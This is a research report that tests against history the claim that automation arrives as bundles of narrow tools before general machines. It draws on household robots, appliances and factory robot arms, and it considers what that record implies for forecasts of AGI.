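# Whether general-purpose automation arrives as a bundle of narrow tools, and what the record implies for AGI

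## The question and how to test it against history

General-purpose automation means a machine or program that can do a wide range of tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The most familiar example is the robot servant. In 1966 the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* showed Able Mabel, a robot maid designed by engineer Meredith Thring. Within ten years, it was supposed to run the bath, make the bed, lay out the day's clothes and vacuum. According to *1966 – Able Mabel*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, the Mabel on screen was a prop, probably with a person inside. A single-purpose machine, the washing machine, took over the laundry instead.

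In factories, in offices and on roads, people have sometimes expected one versatile machine, but customers bought a collection of specialised ones. The opposite has also happened. A smartphone serves as a camera, a music player, a map and a torch, and a single language model can draft a letter, translate it and check the arithmetic. Which pattern is more common matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system, or a group of systems, able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. If automation usually arrives in pieces, perhaps AGI will too, as Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson have argued in different ways. But if separate tools are usually combined into one product later, the period of narrow AI tools may be temporary.

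### Terms

A narrow tool is a device or program built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a dishwasher or a payroll program. *What the Home of the Future is Missing Today*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes two paths in household robotics. One leads toward Rosie, the all-purpose robot maid of the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, and the other toward the Roomba, which cleans floors. The article likens Rosie to a Swiss army knife and the Roomba to a well-made corkscrew.

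A bundle is a set of separate narrow tools that together cover much of the work people had expected one general machine to do, with people or organisations connecting the tools' work. In a kitchen, for example, the kettle, the toaster and the dishwasher each do one job, and a person fills them, empties them and carries things between them.

A general agent is one system that chooses and carries out the steps of many different tasks by itself. Examples would include Rosie, the robot maid in The Jetsons, and an AI assistant that, when told to "sort out my move to Leeds", could find a van, change the addresses and deal with the gas company.

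A general platform is one general technology that reaches users mostly inside specialised products. Households buy fans, refrigerators and drills that contain electric motors, but they rarely buy a motor on its own, although shops did once sell a "home motor" with attachments. In *Unbundling AI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans predicted in 2023 that language models would often reach users in the same way, with the general system hidden behind single-purpose interfaces.

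Regrouping happens when one general product absorbs several earlier narrow tools. The smartphone, the standard example, absorbed the pocket camera and the music player after both had sold well as separate devices.

The definition of AGI includes the words "or a group of systems" so that it doesn't decide the question in advance. If it required a single system, no bundle of tools could qualify, however much of the world's work the bundle did.

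### The claim

The claim that "the robot servant never came" is too vague to test, and it is becoming outdated. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X sold out its first-year production of 10,000 household humanoids in five days and planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026. Humanoid robots are also available as a cleaning service. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gave a price of €26 an hour and mentioned a waiting list, and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported on a San Francisco company that offers such a service.

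So the claim has to be about which machines come first and how much of the work they do. Its falsifiable form is that when people expect one general machine to take over a varied body of work, narrow tools take over much of that work before any general machine does, and narrow tools still do most of the automated part today.

Either half of the claim can be false on its own. The half about order is false if a general machine was in ordinary use before narrow tools had made much progress. The half about share is false if a general product now does most of what machines do in that field, even if only narrow tools were used there for fifty years.

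Narrow tools have taken over "much" of the work once ordinary customers rely on them for several of the main tasks in the original promise. They do "most" of it if they account for more than half of the automated work, measured by hours of labour or, where nobody has counted the hours, by products in use. A machine is "general" in a given case if it covers most of the distinct tasks in the promise. Work that people still do by hand, such as folding most shirts, is not evidence for either narrow tools or general machines.

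Bill Gates made a version of this claim in advance, so it is not purely hindsight. In his Scientific American essay *A Robot in Every Home* (2007), he wrote that some domestic robots might look like the humanoids of fiction, but that more would be mobile devices that "perform specific household tasks". He added that the new machines would be so specialised and so common that people probably would not call them robots.

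As Gates's remark about names suggests, whether robots have arrived can depend on what counts as a robot. In the ASME article, the roboticist Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee suggests that a device may already count if it senses its surroundings, makes some decision based on what it senses, and then acts physically on the world. A "smart" washing machine could qualify, and by that definition robots have been doing laundry for some time. But Able Mabel's appeal was the range of her chores, and calling a washing machine a robot doesn't let it do more chores. This report therefore scores by task, regardless of what a device is called.

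### Generality and agency

Generality is how many different tasks a system can do. Agency is how far the system itself, rather than a person, chooses and carries out the steps. People tend to confuse the two because the robot servants of fiction have a lot of both, and the word "agent" adds to the confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the term still has no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI, which describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition is based on language models directing their own processes and use of tools. Neither definition requires generality, so a program that only rebooks cancelled flights could satisfy both.

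*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is the clearest attempt to score generality and agency separately. It rates AI systems on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The paper defines agency more broadly than we do here, counting generality as part of it. Its autonomy scale is the closest match to our sense of agency, which is about who chooses and carries out the steps. The autonomy and generality scales both run from 0 to 5.

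| System | Autonomy | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four. At level 4, a system performs all its tasks alone in certain circumstances, with human oversight in the rest. Its generality is only 2, meaning mastery of a closely related set of tasks, because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 has the two scores the other way round. It could translate, give advice and write code, but a person had to start every task and check every result. These ratings are the judgement of two people, and the chatbots in the table are old. Coding agents now take many steps from a single prompt. Still, the Waymo car is enough to show that a system can be high on one scale and low on the other.

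Other work also treats the scales as separable. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experiment on how people assign causal responsibility, uses scenarios that vary an AI's autonomy but not its generality. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that agents can call, attributes an agent's autonomy to how someone has configured the system, regardless of which tools it can access. A model with a thousand tools could do more, but a person may still have to approve each step.

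A general product need not be a general agent. The smartphone replaced many separate gadgets, but its owner still chose every step. Its generality counts against the claim, but the smartphone provides very little evidence about whether one machine will run a household or a company by itself.

### The scoring sheet

Every case gets the same five questions.

1. Who promised a general machine, what was it supposed to do, and by when?
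2. What first took over the work?
3. How many of the promised tasks does the leading product cover?
4. Who or what joins the pieces?
5. Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones?

To be tested against history, a promise needs a date and a list of tasks, and the record should include its hedges. In *Visit to the World's Fair of 2014*, Isaac Asimov (1964) imagined a robot housemaid "capable of general picking-up, arranging, cleaning and manipulation of various appliances". He also made it large, clumsy and slow, put it in an exhibition hall, and wrote that robots in 2014 would "neither be common nor very good". Scoring this as a promise of a robot maid in every home would misrepresent it. The BBC made a bolder forecast, recorded by Bartneck, that Able Mabel would take ten years and a million pounds.

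The first machine to take over the work has to be one that ordinary customers used, so demonstrations do not count. Thring did build a working machine, and *1962 – Table-Clearing Robot*, another Cyberneticzoo page, explains how it worked. A photoelectric eye found the mug, pressure sensors detected when the hand had a firm grip, and a turntable carried the mug away to make room for the next one. Thring meant it as a test of principles for a "house-working robot", but it was a narrow tool and still at the exhibition stage.

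The number of tasks includes only those the product finishes well enough for people to rely on, not every request it accepts. People could ask Amazon's Alexa anything, but, as Evans points out, it could answer only some tens of things, because a person at the company had to build each answer by hand. It could give cricket scores, for example, because someone at Amazon had built a module for them.

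On the sheet, agency concerns who or what joins the pieces. In a bundle, a person or an organisation joins them, as when a factory pays an engineering firm to make six machines work as a line. Sometimes the human is out of sight. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among the jobs of 1X's Neo and adds that the robot still needs help. According to The Robot Report, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide Neo remotely through a chore it does not know. A chore done that way is human labour through a remote-controlled body and should not count as automated work of any kind.

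The answers yield two scores. A case scores "narrow first" if narrow tools took over much of the work before any general machine did, and "narrow still" if narrow tools do most of the automated work today. Each score can be yes, no, or mixed if the evidence is split. Yes on both means that a bundle of narrow tools arrived first and remained. Yes followed by no means regrouping. No on both means that the general machine arrived first and was not displaced. No followed by yes, an unusual combination, means that a general product came first and specialised ones then took its work away. This happens on a small scale. Evans notes that a small business could run its invoices entirely in Excel, or buy QuickBooks.

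### Which unit to score

The choice of unit can decide a score before anyone looks at the evidence. A factory robot arm is about as general as hardware gets, since the same arm can weld, paint or stack boxes. But once it is bolted to the floor with a welding torch and a program for one car door, it makes one set of welds. Someone who counts arms will conclude that general machines took over the factory, while someone who counts installations will conclude that narrow ones did, and neither has made a factual mistake. Phones raise the same problem, because the same phone can be counted as one device or as a hundred apps.

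Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same difficulty with AI. The profile of one underlying model can change a great deal with the tools and setting people give it, and they leave open the question of when one agent becomes a different agent. A historical test has to settle that question with a rule, even a slightly arbitrary one. The rule here is to score what the user can get done without buying or building something new.

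| Machine | General if one counts | Narrow if one counts | Score under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory robot arm | the arm in the catalogue | the arm as installed | Narrow |
| Smartphone | the device | each app | General |
| Contract-review program built on a language model | the model | the program | Narrow, on a general platform |

To use a welding arm for stacking boxes, its owner must buy a gripper and pay for new programming, whereas a phone can already take photographs, plan routes and serve as an alarm clock.

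The rule needs some clarification. The user is whoever had the work in the first place. For the contract-review program, that is the law firm, which can use it only to review contracts. The software company that rents the underlying model gets something far more general, but it is not the user because it had no contracts to review. Giving instructions in ordinary language does not count as building, since a human servant would need instructions too. Nor does asking an AI system for a small program that the system then writes, because the machine has done the new task itself. A download counts as buying only if it is paid for. If software joins the pieces, so that a dozen specialised programs handle a single request out of the user's sight, the user has a general product. The answer about who joins the pieces should then record what is happening inside.

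The rule underrates machines that are nearly general. It gives the same score to a robot arm that a technician could retrain in an afternoon and one that would need six months and a new production line. This loses information and tilts the test somewhat toward the claim in factories. But scoring machines by what they could do after enough further work would be worse, because almost anything with a processor would then count as general. Where switching tasks takes much less time or work than it used to, the answer about how many tasks the product covers should include that change, because it is what the early part of a regrouping would look like.

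### Which cases have to be included

A list of toasters, welding robots and robot vacuum cleaners would confirm the claim without testing it. The examples that come to mind first nearly all support the claim, so relying on them would introduce selection bias. Of the five cases here, a supporter would expect housework and factories to fit. Aircraft and cars are less obvious, since a driverless taxi does a driver's whole job in the places where it runs, but does no other job.

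Computing and AI research are included because they might contradict the claim. Offices once had typewriters, adding machines and filing cabinets, and now have one kind of machine on every desk. The unit rule is meant to determine whether that machine counts as a general product or as a general platform full of narrow programs. AI research had decades of separate programs for chess, speech and translation before language models took on many such jobs at once. It is also the closest of the five cases to AGI, so leaving it out would omit the most directly relevant evidence.

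Gates's essay shows what a history without computing would miss. He predicts specialised household devices as part of a longer comparison between the robotics of 2007 and the computer industry of the mid-1970s, with its expensive specialised machines for business, niche products for enthusiasts and few common standards. The computer industry did not stay that way. If his comparison is sound, the robot vacuum cleaner is an early product of an industry that later becomes general, and his prediction about specialised devices was right only for a while.

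## Housework: robot servants and household appliances

Housework is the easiest case for the claim, and people have predicted robot servants for long enough that several of the dates have passed.

### The promised servant

In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, asked experts to predict when inventions would arrive over the next fifty years. The study, published as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. RAND approached roughly 150 people, and 82 answered at least one round. The automation panel's list includes the widespread use of robots to collect refuse, inspect sewers and work "as household slaves".

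The list seems to run from the earliest expected date to the latest. Robot services come after automatic decision-making by managers (median 1979) and before a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (median 1990), so the panel's median for robot services probably fell in the 1980s. But Gordon and Helmer also mention household robots in their sketch of the year 2100, a date for which they said there was no consensus. They don't explain the gap, but it may have arisen because the panel was dating three things at once and some members were thinking mainly of the sewers.

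Thring and the BBC were more definite, predicting a robot maid in 1976. According to *1966*, their demonstration ran the film in reverse to make the robot, Able Mabel, appear to plug itself in to recharge. A 1967 article in *The Futurist*, excerpted by Gizmodo, treated the household robot as the ordinary option and suggested a live-in ape for 21st-century homes without "a robot in the broom closet". The idea of the ape also came from the RAND study. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a retrospective for RAND, Bauman conceded that animals are not doing our housework yet.

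People again expected household robots in the 1980s. Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow* links this to the spread of industrial robots, especially in Japan, which led people to think that domestic ones would soon follow.

Later readers have sometimes overstated how accurate these forecasts were. Scientific American (2014) credited Asimov with anticipating "single-duty household robots", but the robot housemaid in his essay was general-purpose. In the passage, as Gizmodo reprinted it, visitors scatter debris on the floor to watch the robot sort it into things to throw away and things to keep. Asimov also wrote that there would be robots for gardening, so the credit is partly deserved.

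### The Home Motor

Companies had offered households a general machine once before. In 1918 the Sears, Roebuck catalogue advertised the Home Motor, a five-pound electric motor that would "lighten the burden of the home". Buyers could attach an egg beater, fan, mixer, grinder or buffer. Kevin Kelly describes the motor in *New Rules for the New Economy*, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Techonology Ignored*. Hamilton Beach advertised a home motor the same year, which could also be used for sewing, sharpening knives and polishing silver, according to the dealer's description in Period Paper's *1918 Ad Hamilton Beach Home Motor Sewing Sharpening*.

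The Home Motor was fairly general but had no agency. A person chose the job, changed the attachment and held the bowl. The motor could do half a dozen light jobs if the buyer had paid for the full set of attachments, but with only the fan attachment it could only be used as a fan.

According to the design writer Donald Norman, as cited by Interesting Thing of the Day, early motors were large, heavy and expensive, so it made sense to buy one and share it among several accessories. As motors became smaller and cheaper, manufacturers built them into devices of all kinds. Norman expected computers to go the same way, the Mail & Guardian reported in 1998. The shift to built-in motors had already begun when the Home Motor was in the Sears catalogue. According to the Sears Archives, the spring 1918 catalogue introduced the company's first electric portable sewing machine, the Franklin, at $38.75.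 Customers who wanted to sew by electricity could therefore buy either a shared motor or a dedicated machine from Sears.

The shared motor survives in some stand mixers, which have a socket that drives a mincer or a pasta roller, though people don't use it to run fans. The electric motor became a general platform, and Kelly argues that it succeeded so thoroughly that people stopped noticing it.

The Home Motor might count against "narrow first" for whipping cream and cooling a room, since a general product may have come first and specialised ones then taken over those tasks. But it could not wash clothes, clean floors or do the dishes, which were much larger parts of housework.

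### What the appliances took over

Those larger jobs went to machines that looked nothing like a servant. Most British homes already had a vacuum cleaner in the 1960s. British household surveys found a washing machine in about 65% of homes in 1970, four years after Able Mabel appeared on television, and in about 97% by 2018, when about half of homes had a dishwasher. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration's 2015 survey found dishwashers in about 80 million homes, roughly a fifth of which did not use them.

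These dates make it harder to judge whether the promise was kept. Laundry is missing from Able Mabel's list of chores, perhaps because so many viewers already had a machine for it. Narrow tools have done badly on the four chores that are listed. A robot vacuum does one of them, a thermostatic tap helps with the bath, and no common appliance makes a bed or chooses a shirt. The tools have done much better on the whole work of a household servant, which is closer to what the RAND panel described. This broader standard fits the claim, which is about a varied body of work rather than one television script. But the script suggests that by the 1960s the robot servant was partly a promise to do whatever chores the appliances had left over.

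The dishwasher shows why so much was left over. A servant at a sink picks up each plate, looks for the dirt and scrubs it off. A dishwasher instead pumps hot water and detergent through spinning arms and over everything in the box at once, often for an hour or more, at temperatures and with chemicals unpleasant for human hands. It doesn't have to find the dirt because it sprays the clean parts too, and it doesn't have to grip anything because a person has already put each plate where the water will reach it.

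That person also scrapes off the food, decides which things would melt or crack, adds the detergent, and later empties the machine and puts everything away. These steps require recognising and handling objects of many shapes, which is the part of the servant's job that the dishwasher's designers avoided. Some also involve taste. The ASME article's writer says her husband thinks nobody else can load the dishwasher properly. Laundry is divided similarly. The machine washes the clothes, and a person sorts them beforehand and folds them afterwards.

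The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that appliances had made housework much less exhausting without giving American housewives much more free time. Families washed their clothes more often and expected cleaner homes. Housewives also took over work that servants, laundresses, husbands and children had done. The sociologist Joann Vanek had found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

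Later research found a larger fall in women's work in the home, especially after the 1960s. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that the time working-age American women spent on it fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and about twelve more by 2005. Men's time rose by about thirteen hours a week over the whole period. Appliances probably account for some of the fall in women's hours, but women also took paid jobs, had fewer children and left more of the work to men.

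Cowan's finding doesn't change the score, because hours saved and work automated are different quantities. If a family used to wash one load a week by hand and now puts five through a machine, the machine does a great deal of work even if the family saves little time. But the finding does show a drawback of a bundle of narrow tools, since each extra load brings more sorting and folding, which people still do by hand.

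### Robot vacuums

The robot vacuum is the only household robot that has sold in very large numbers. iRobot introduced the Roomba in 2002 and went on to sell more than 50 million robots. The market research firm IDC put worldwide 2024 shipments from all makers at about 20 million. Epoch AI, a research group that published an assessment of robot abilities in 2026, values the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion and says it is expected to double within five years.

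iRobot itself did not last as an independent company. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan that handed it to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots. This is weak evidence against narrow tools, since people were still buying robot vacuums. They were increasingly buying them from Chinese competitors such as Roborock.

Robot vacuums do have the weaknesses one would expect of a narrow tool. A friend of the ASME writer loved her Roomba for most of a year but got rid of it in 2019, after it ran over a mess the cat had left and ruined a carpet because it couldn't tell that it shouldn't clean there.

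Many newer models also mop, and Roborock's Saros Z70, launched in 2025, has a small folding arm for picking up things like socks. In the ASME article, Steve Cousins of Relay Robotics, which makes delivery robots for hotels, recommends this approach of starting with the simplest useful machine and adding to it. He argues that starting with a general design adds so much complexity that the robot can't deliver any value. Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that most of the companies that tried to build a mechanical maid no longer exist.

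### Home robots in 2026

A new group of companies is trying again, with much better software. Epoch AI lists 1X's Neo at $20,000, or $500 a month, and Figure's humanoid, Figure 03, at $130,000. Unitree's G1, a humanoid that another company has trained to water plants, costs $13,500.

The companies' videos make it hard to tell what these robots can do, because many clips are short, edited or sped up, and a person may be controlling the robot. Epoch AI judged that Neo's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous. Remote help from 1X employees is also part of the product.

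Epoch AI's assessment leaves out remote-controlled work and grades each task by the best robot available for it, whether or not it is a humanoid. The scale has five steps:

1. **Early research stage.** Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and the core abilities are unproven even in controlled settings.
2. **Significant limits in lab.** Robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
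3. **Validated in lab.** Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings, so real use could be considered.
4. **Pilot deployment.** Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations.
5. **Production deployment.** Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

None of the six household tasks gets past the third step.

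| Task | Step | What robots have shown | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold basic laundry | 3 | T-shirts, towels and trousers, including unfamiliar items in a new home | Commercial use on the full range of ordinary clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | 3 | Putting things away and making beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first attempt |
| Clean a kitchen | 2 | Loading a dishwasher, wiping counters, washing a greasy pan | One robot that does the whole job |
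| Take out the trash | 2 | Carrying a bag out of a building, dropping one into an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | 2 | Picking up a can, walking to a plant and pouring | Keeping water off leaves and floors, and coping with new plants |
| Cook simple meals | 1 | Grilling meat, making an omelette or a peanut butter sandwich | Complete recipes, and learning new ones from a few examples |

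Laundry folding and tidying are the two tasks closest to practical use, and also the two with good evidence of transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places or tasks without much retraining. The evidence comes mainly from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. One of its models folded 50 items it had not encountered before, in a home that was also new to it. An earlier model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar homes nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test homes.

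Transfer matters more in a house than in most workplaces. A warehouse manager can arrange the building around the robot, but a home keeps changing as the family buys new pans or moves the sofa. Siddharth Srivastava of Arizona State University points out in the ASME article that homes, unlike roads, have no lanes or traffic lights. Changes within a task may be harder for a robot than moving to a new home. Epoch AI notes that robots have hardly been tested on such changes, which include dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that is nearly full.

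Reliability falls as the clothes get more awkward to handle. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans, and someone has to button the shirts first. Its robot takes about twenty times as long as a person with an inside-out T-shirt. The failures are a bigger problem than the slowness, because the owner can be out while the robot works, but somebody has to check the pile afterwards.

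The robots with the best commercial record do a much narrower job. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. They were the first robots controlled by modern AI to earn money from folding. They have also folded shirts in demonstrations, but paying customers use them for towels and napkins, which are flat rectangles.

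Cooking shows the same difference between general robots and single-purpose appliances. Epoch AI found no robot that had made pasta or a salad, apart from specialised machines like the Thermomix, a heated food processor. Cooking's grade is low partly because the definition is demanding. A robot must be able to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, so one that could only cook the same three dinners would fail, even if it cooked them perfectly. That requirement is reasonable for a general servant, but many households would pay for a robot that cooked only three dinners.

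The evidence for generality is better in the software. Most of the leading home robots use a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. The Toyota Research Institute compared an adapted foundation model with models trained for one task each, across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The foundation model did as well or better on nearly all the tasks, but it still needed additional training for them, as the best robots do for the harder tasks in Epoch AI's assessment. So a developer who wants a robot to fold laundry may now do best to start from a general model, even if the finished robot does nothing else.

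Epoch AI's grades are one group's reading of evidence supplied mostly by companies. Robots have also been improving quickly, so individual grades may soon be out of date. Even if every grade were one step too low, none of the six tasks would have reached production deployment.

### The score for housework

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who promised what, and by when? | Thring and the BBC promised a robot maid by 1976. The RAND panel expected robots "as household slaves", probably in the 1980s. |
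| What first took over the work? | Vacuum cleaners, washing machines and dishwashers |
| How many promised tasks does the leading product cover? | Usually one, or two for a robot vacuum that also mops |
| Who or what joins the pieces? | Someone in the household |
| Did a general product later absorb the narrow ones? | No |

Housework fits the "narrow first" pattern. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and dishwashers were in ordinary use decades before anyone could order a Neo robot. The main doubt is which list of chores to use, but only a very literal reading of Able Mabel's list would change the answer.

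It also scores yes on "narrow still", by a wide margin. 1X's first year of production was 10,000 robots, whereas about 20 million robot vacuums shipped in 2024 and far more washing machines are already in use. The humanoid cleaning services mentioned in the first section are too small to affect the comparison.

The second score could eventually change even if people keep their dishwashers. A smartphone made the pocket camera unnecessary, but a robot that loads the dishwasher still needs the dishwasher. Asimov's housemaid was also going to operate appliances, and Epoch AI's kitchen task begins with loading the dirty dishes and starting a wash. If Neo or a successor can reliably take plates from the table, run them through the dishwasher and put them away, it will count as a general product under the unit rule, because one request will get the whole job done, with the robot doing the loading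 and unloading that a person does now.

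## Factories: universal robot arms and single-task installations

Unlike households, factories have had a machine that can do many jobs, the programmable robot arm, since 1961, but they have mostly used each arm for a single job.

### Devol's universal machine

The American inventor George Devol filed a patent application in 1954, *Programmed article transfer*, that described "a more or less general purpose machine that has universal application". The patent office granted it on 13 June 1961, according to The Henry Ford's museum record, *Patent, "Programmed Article Transfer," 1961*. The word "robot" doesn't appear in the patent, as Tedium (2018) points out.

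Devol wanted to reduce the cost of moving parts in factories. A factory could pay people to do it, which was flexible but expensive, or buy a machine controlled by cams. Cams are shaped pieces of metal that push a mechanism through the same movements on every turn. Engineers had to design each cam machine for its task, so only very large production runs justified one. Devol proposed storing the movements as a magnetic recording that the owner could erase and replace. A manufacturer could then build one standard machine in large numbers, and buyers could switch it between jobs with a "quick change-over".

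The recording was a list of coded positions. As the arm moved, a sensor travelled along a row of notched iron strips, and the notches gave the arm's current position in the same code. The controller moved the arm until the two codes matched, slowing it just beforehand to prevent overshooting. An arm controlled this way can return to the same spot all day, which works as long as each part is where the programmer planned for it to be.

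Devol gave no date, and he limited his claim to work "where cyclic control is to be desired", meaning work that repeats in cycles. In his main example, a machine on rails in a warehouse would take cartons from pallets and put them on a conveyor, filling a truck with the goods on an order. Robots eventually did that kind of work, but they were first used in car factories.

### What the first robots did

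Devol and the entrepreneur Joseph Engelberger founded Unimation to build the machine, which they called the Unimate. The first Unimate on an assembly line started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in Trenton, New Jersey, where it unloaded a die-casting press, a machine that forces molten metal into a mould. The press and the date come from The Henry Ford, which now owns the robot. The plant made door handles, gearshift knobs and other car interior fittings, and the Unimate stacked the hot castings, according to Assembly Magazine.

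History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot* adds that this robot welded the castings onto car bodies. That detail probably comes from later Unimates, since a plant that made door handles would have had few car bodies to weld.

Assembly Magazine reports that the first Unimate cost $25,000 and took about an hour to program, and that General Motors ordered 66 more three years later for a new plant in Lordstown, Ohio. By 1969 the company was using Unimates for spot welding, which joins sheets of metal at a series of small points. The plant could build 110 cars an hour, supposedly twice the rate of any other car factory, according to Hackaday (2022). Chrysler, Ford and Fiat also bought robots for spot welding and machine tending (loading and unloading other machines), according to another Assembly Magazine article.

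Unimation's business still grew slowly. GlobalSpec's *The curious history of robots* says the company took 19 years to make a profit. The company found some of its best prospects in Japan, through a 1968 partnership with Kawasaki.

Casting, welding and machine tending suited Devol's design because the arm could repeat the same movements while the factory delivered each part to the same place. The work was also hot, heavy or dangerous, so people were glad to give it up. But factories had automated plenty of work before the Unimate. Devol mentioned cam-controlled machines, automatic machine tools, and weaving and knitting machines that already ran from programs.

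### How an arm becomes an installation

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade association, still defines an industrial robot in terms Devol would have recognised, as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that moves in three or more axes. However, the arm comes from the manufacturer without a hand or an assigned task.

If a factory wants an arm to move castings from a press to a drilling machine, an engineer first has to choose a gripper. McKinsey's *Industrial robotics* reports that suppliers often specialise in one type, such as mechanical fingers, vacuum cups or magnets, and that others make custom grippers for particular materials. A gripper that fits a casting may be useless for a sheet of glass.

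The castings then need fixtures, which are trays, clamps or guides that hold every part in the same position. With good fixtures, the robot doesn't need to search for parts because someone has already found and positioned them.

Next, a programmer sets the arm's path and timing and connects its controls to the press and the drill, so that the arm doesn't reach into a closed mould. A fence or a scanner has to protect people nearby, because a fast steel arm without good sensors can't detect them. *The Next Generation of Robots Is Here* (Thompson, 2021) describes how factories kept robots in cages for decades.

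An integrator, a firm that designs and assembles such installations, often does all of this. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) found in a research brief for MIT that manufacturers often have to call the integrator back for even small changes to a line. Robot makers use different programming interfaces and communication protocols, so experience with one system may be little help with the next. One large integrator told researchers, in a study covered by The Robot Report, that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not." As a result, robots often pay for themselves only in high-volume production at large firms.

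*Industrial Robot Integration*, an engineering firm's guide for buyers, gives typical costs. The last column below is a rough judgement of which costs recur when the owner gives the arm a new task.

| Part of the installation | Share of cost | Typical spending | Pay again for a new task? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm and controller | 30–40% | $40,000–90,000 | No |
| Gripper and tooling | 10–20% | $12,000–40,000 | Usually |
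| Fixtures and part presentation | 10–15% | $10,000–30,000 | Usually |
| Safety guarding and scanners | 8–12% | $8,000–25,000 | Sometimes |
| Controls, integration and programming | 25–35% | $35,000–80,000 | Mostly |
| Commissioning and training | 5–8% | $6,000–15,000 | Mostly |

On these figures, the general-purpose part is only about a third of the price. If the owner kept the arm and the guarding but paid for everything else again, a change of task would cost between $63,000 and $165,000, more than the arm itself cost. This estimate is high, because some of the controls and tooling would carry over, and it relies on one firm's typical prices, which won't fit every factory. Still, Devol's "quick change-over" would describe the whole installation only if the arm were very easy to adapt.

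### Five million robots

Most of the world's industrial robots are recent purchases by Asian factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. That brought the number in operation to a record 5 million. China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

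*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) sorts its headline figures by the customer's industry rather than by the robot's job, so they don't show how many robots weld or pack boxes. In 2024, electronics makers bought 24% of new robots, car makers 23%, the metal and machinery industry 16%, and food and drink companies only 4%. In China, car makers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

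According to Epoch AI, the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted routines or a remote operator's commands. Its example is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Robots that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do are a small fraction of the total.

Ben Armstrong of MIT's Industrial Performance Center said in 2022 that slightly fewer than 10% of American manufacturers had deployed robots, and blamed high integration costs, design limitations and workforce problems, according to MIT Sloan. Müller makes a similar point about small and medium-sized firms, and says that the supply of integrators is often the bottleneck. These firms make many products in small numbers, so they should have benefited most if the general machine were as easy to redeploy as Devol hoped.

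### Flexible factories in the 1980s

General Motors spent heavily on robots in the 1980s, partly so that plants could change models without replacing their machinery. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, became the best-known disappointment of that effort. Press reports described painting robots that sprayed one another instead of the cars. Meanwhile NUMMI, a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, was building cars more efficiently in an old California plant with much less new automation.

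It is hard to judge general machines from Hamtramck, because General Motors was introducing a new plant, new cars and new software there at the same time. NUMMI's advantage also came largely from the way Toyota organised work. Still, the comparison shows that General Motors had a cheaper way to improve its factories than buying more flexible robots.

Flexible manufacturing systems are a cleaner test. Each is a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic transport, so it can switch between parts without a long stoppage. A 1986 survey published by NIST, the American standards agency, classified 258 installations worldwide as flexible systems. *Postindustrial Manufacturing*, published the same year by Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School, compared American and Japanese systems. The American systems made an average of 10 different parts each, and the Japanese ones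 made 93.

So American companies had bought flexible equipment and were using it almost like the specialised machines it was meant to replace. The Japanese figure shows that the hardware could make a wider variety of parts. Jaikumar blamed management, particularly the way American firms moved their engineers elsewhere once a system was running. Even 93 parts is a narrow range, though, because all of them were metal pieces cut by machine tools.

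Some of the American buyers may not have needed the flexibility. The National Academies observed that such systems were worth more to manufacturers that worked in batches and often changed their designs than to mass producers of standard parts. A car plant that needs the same weld for six years gains little from a robot that can do other jobs. Factories are therefore a somewhat unfair test of general machines, because the customers with the most money for robots have had the least use for generality.

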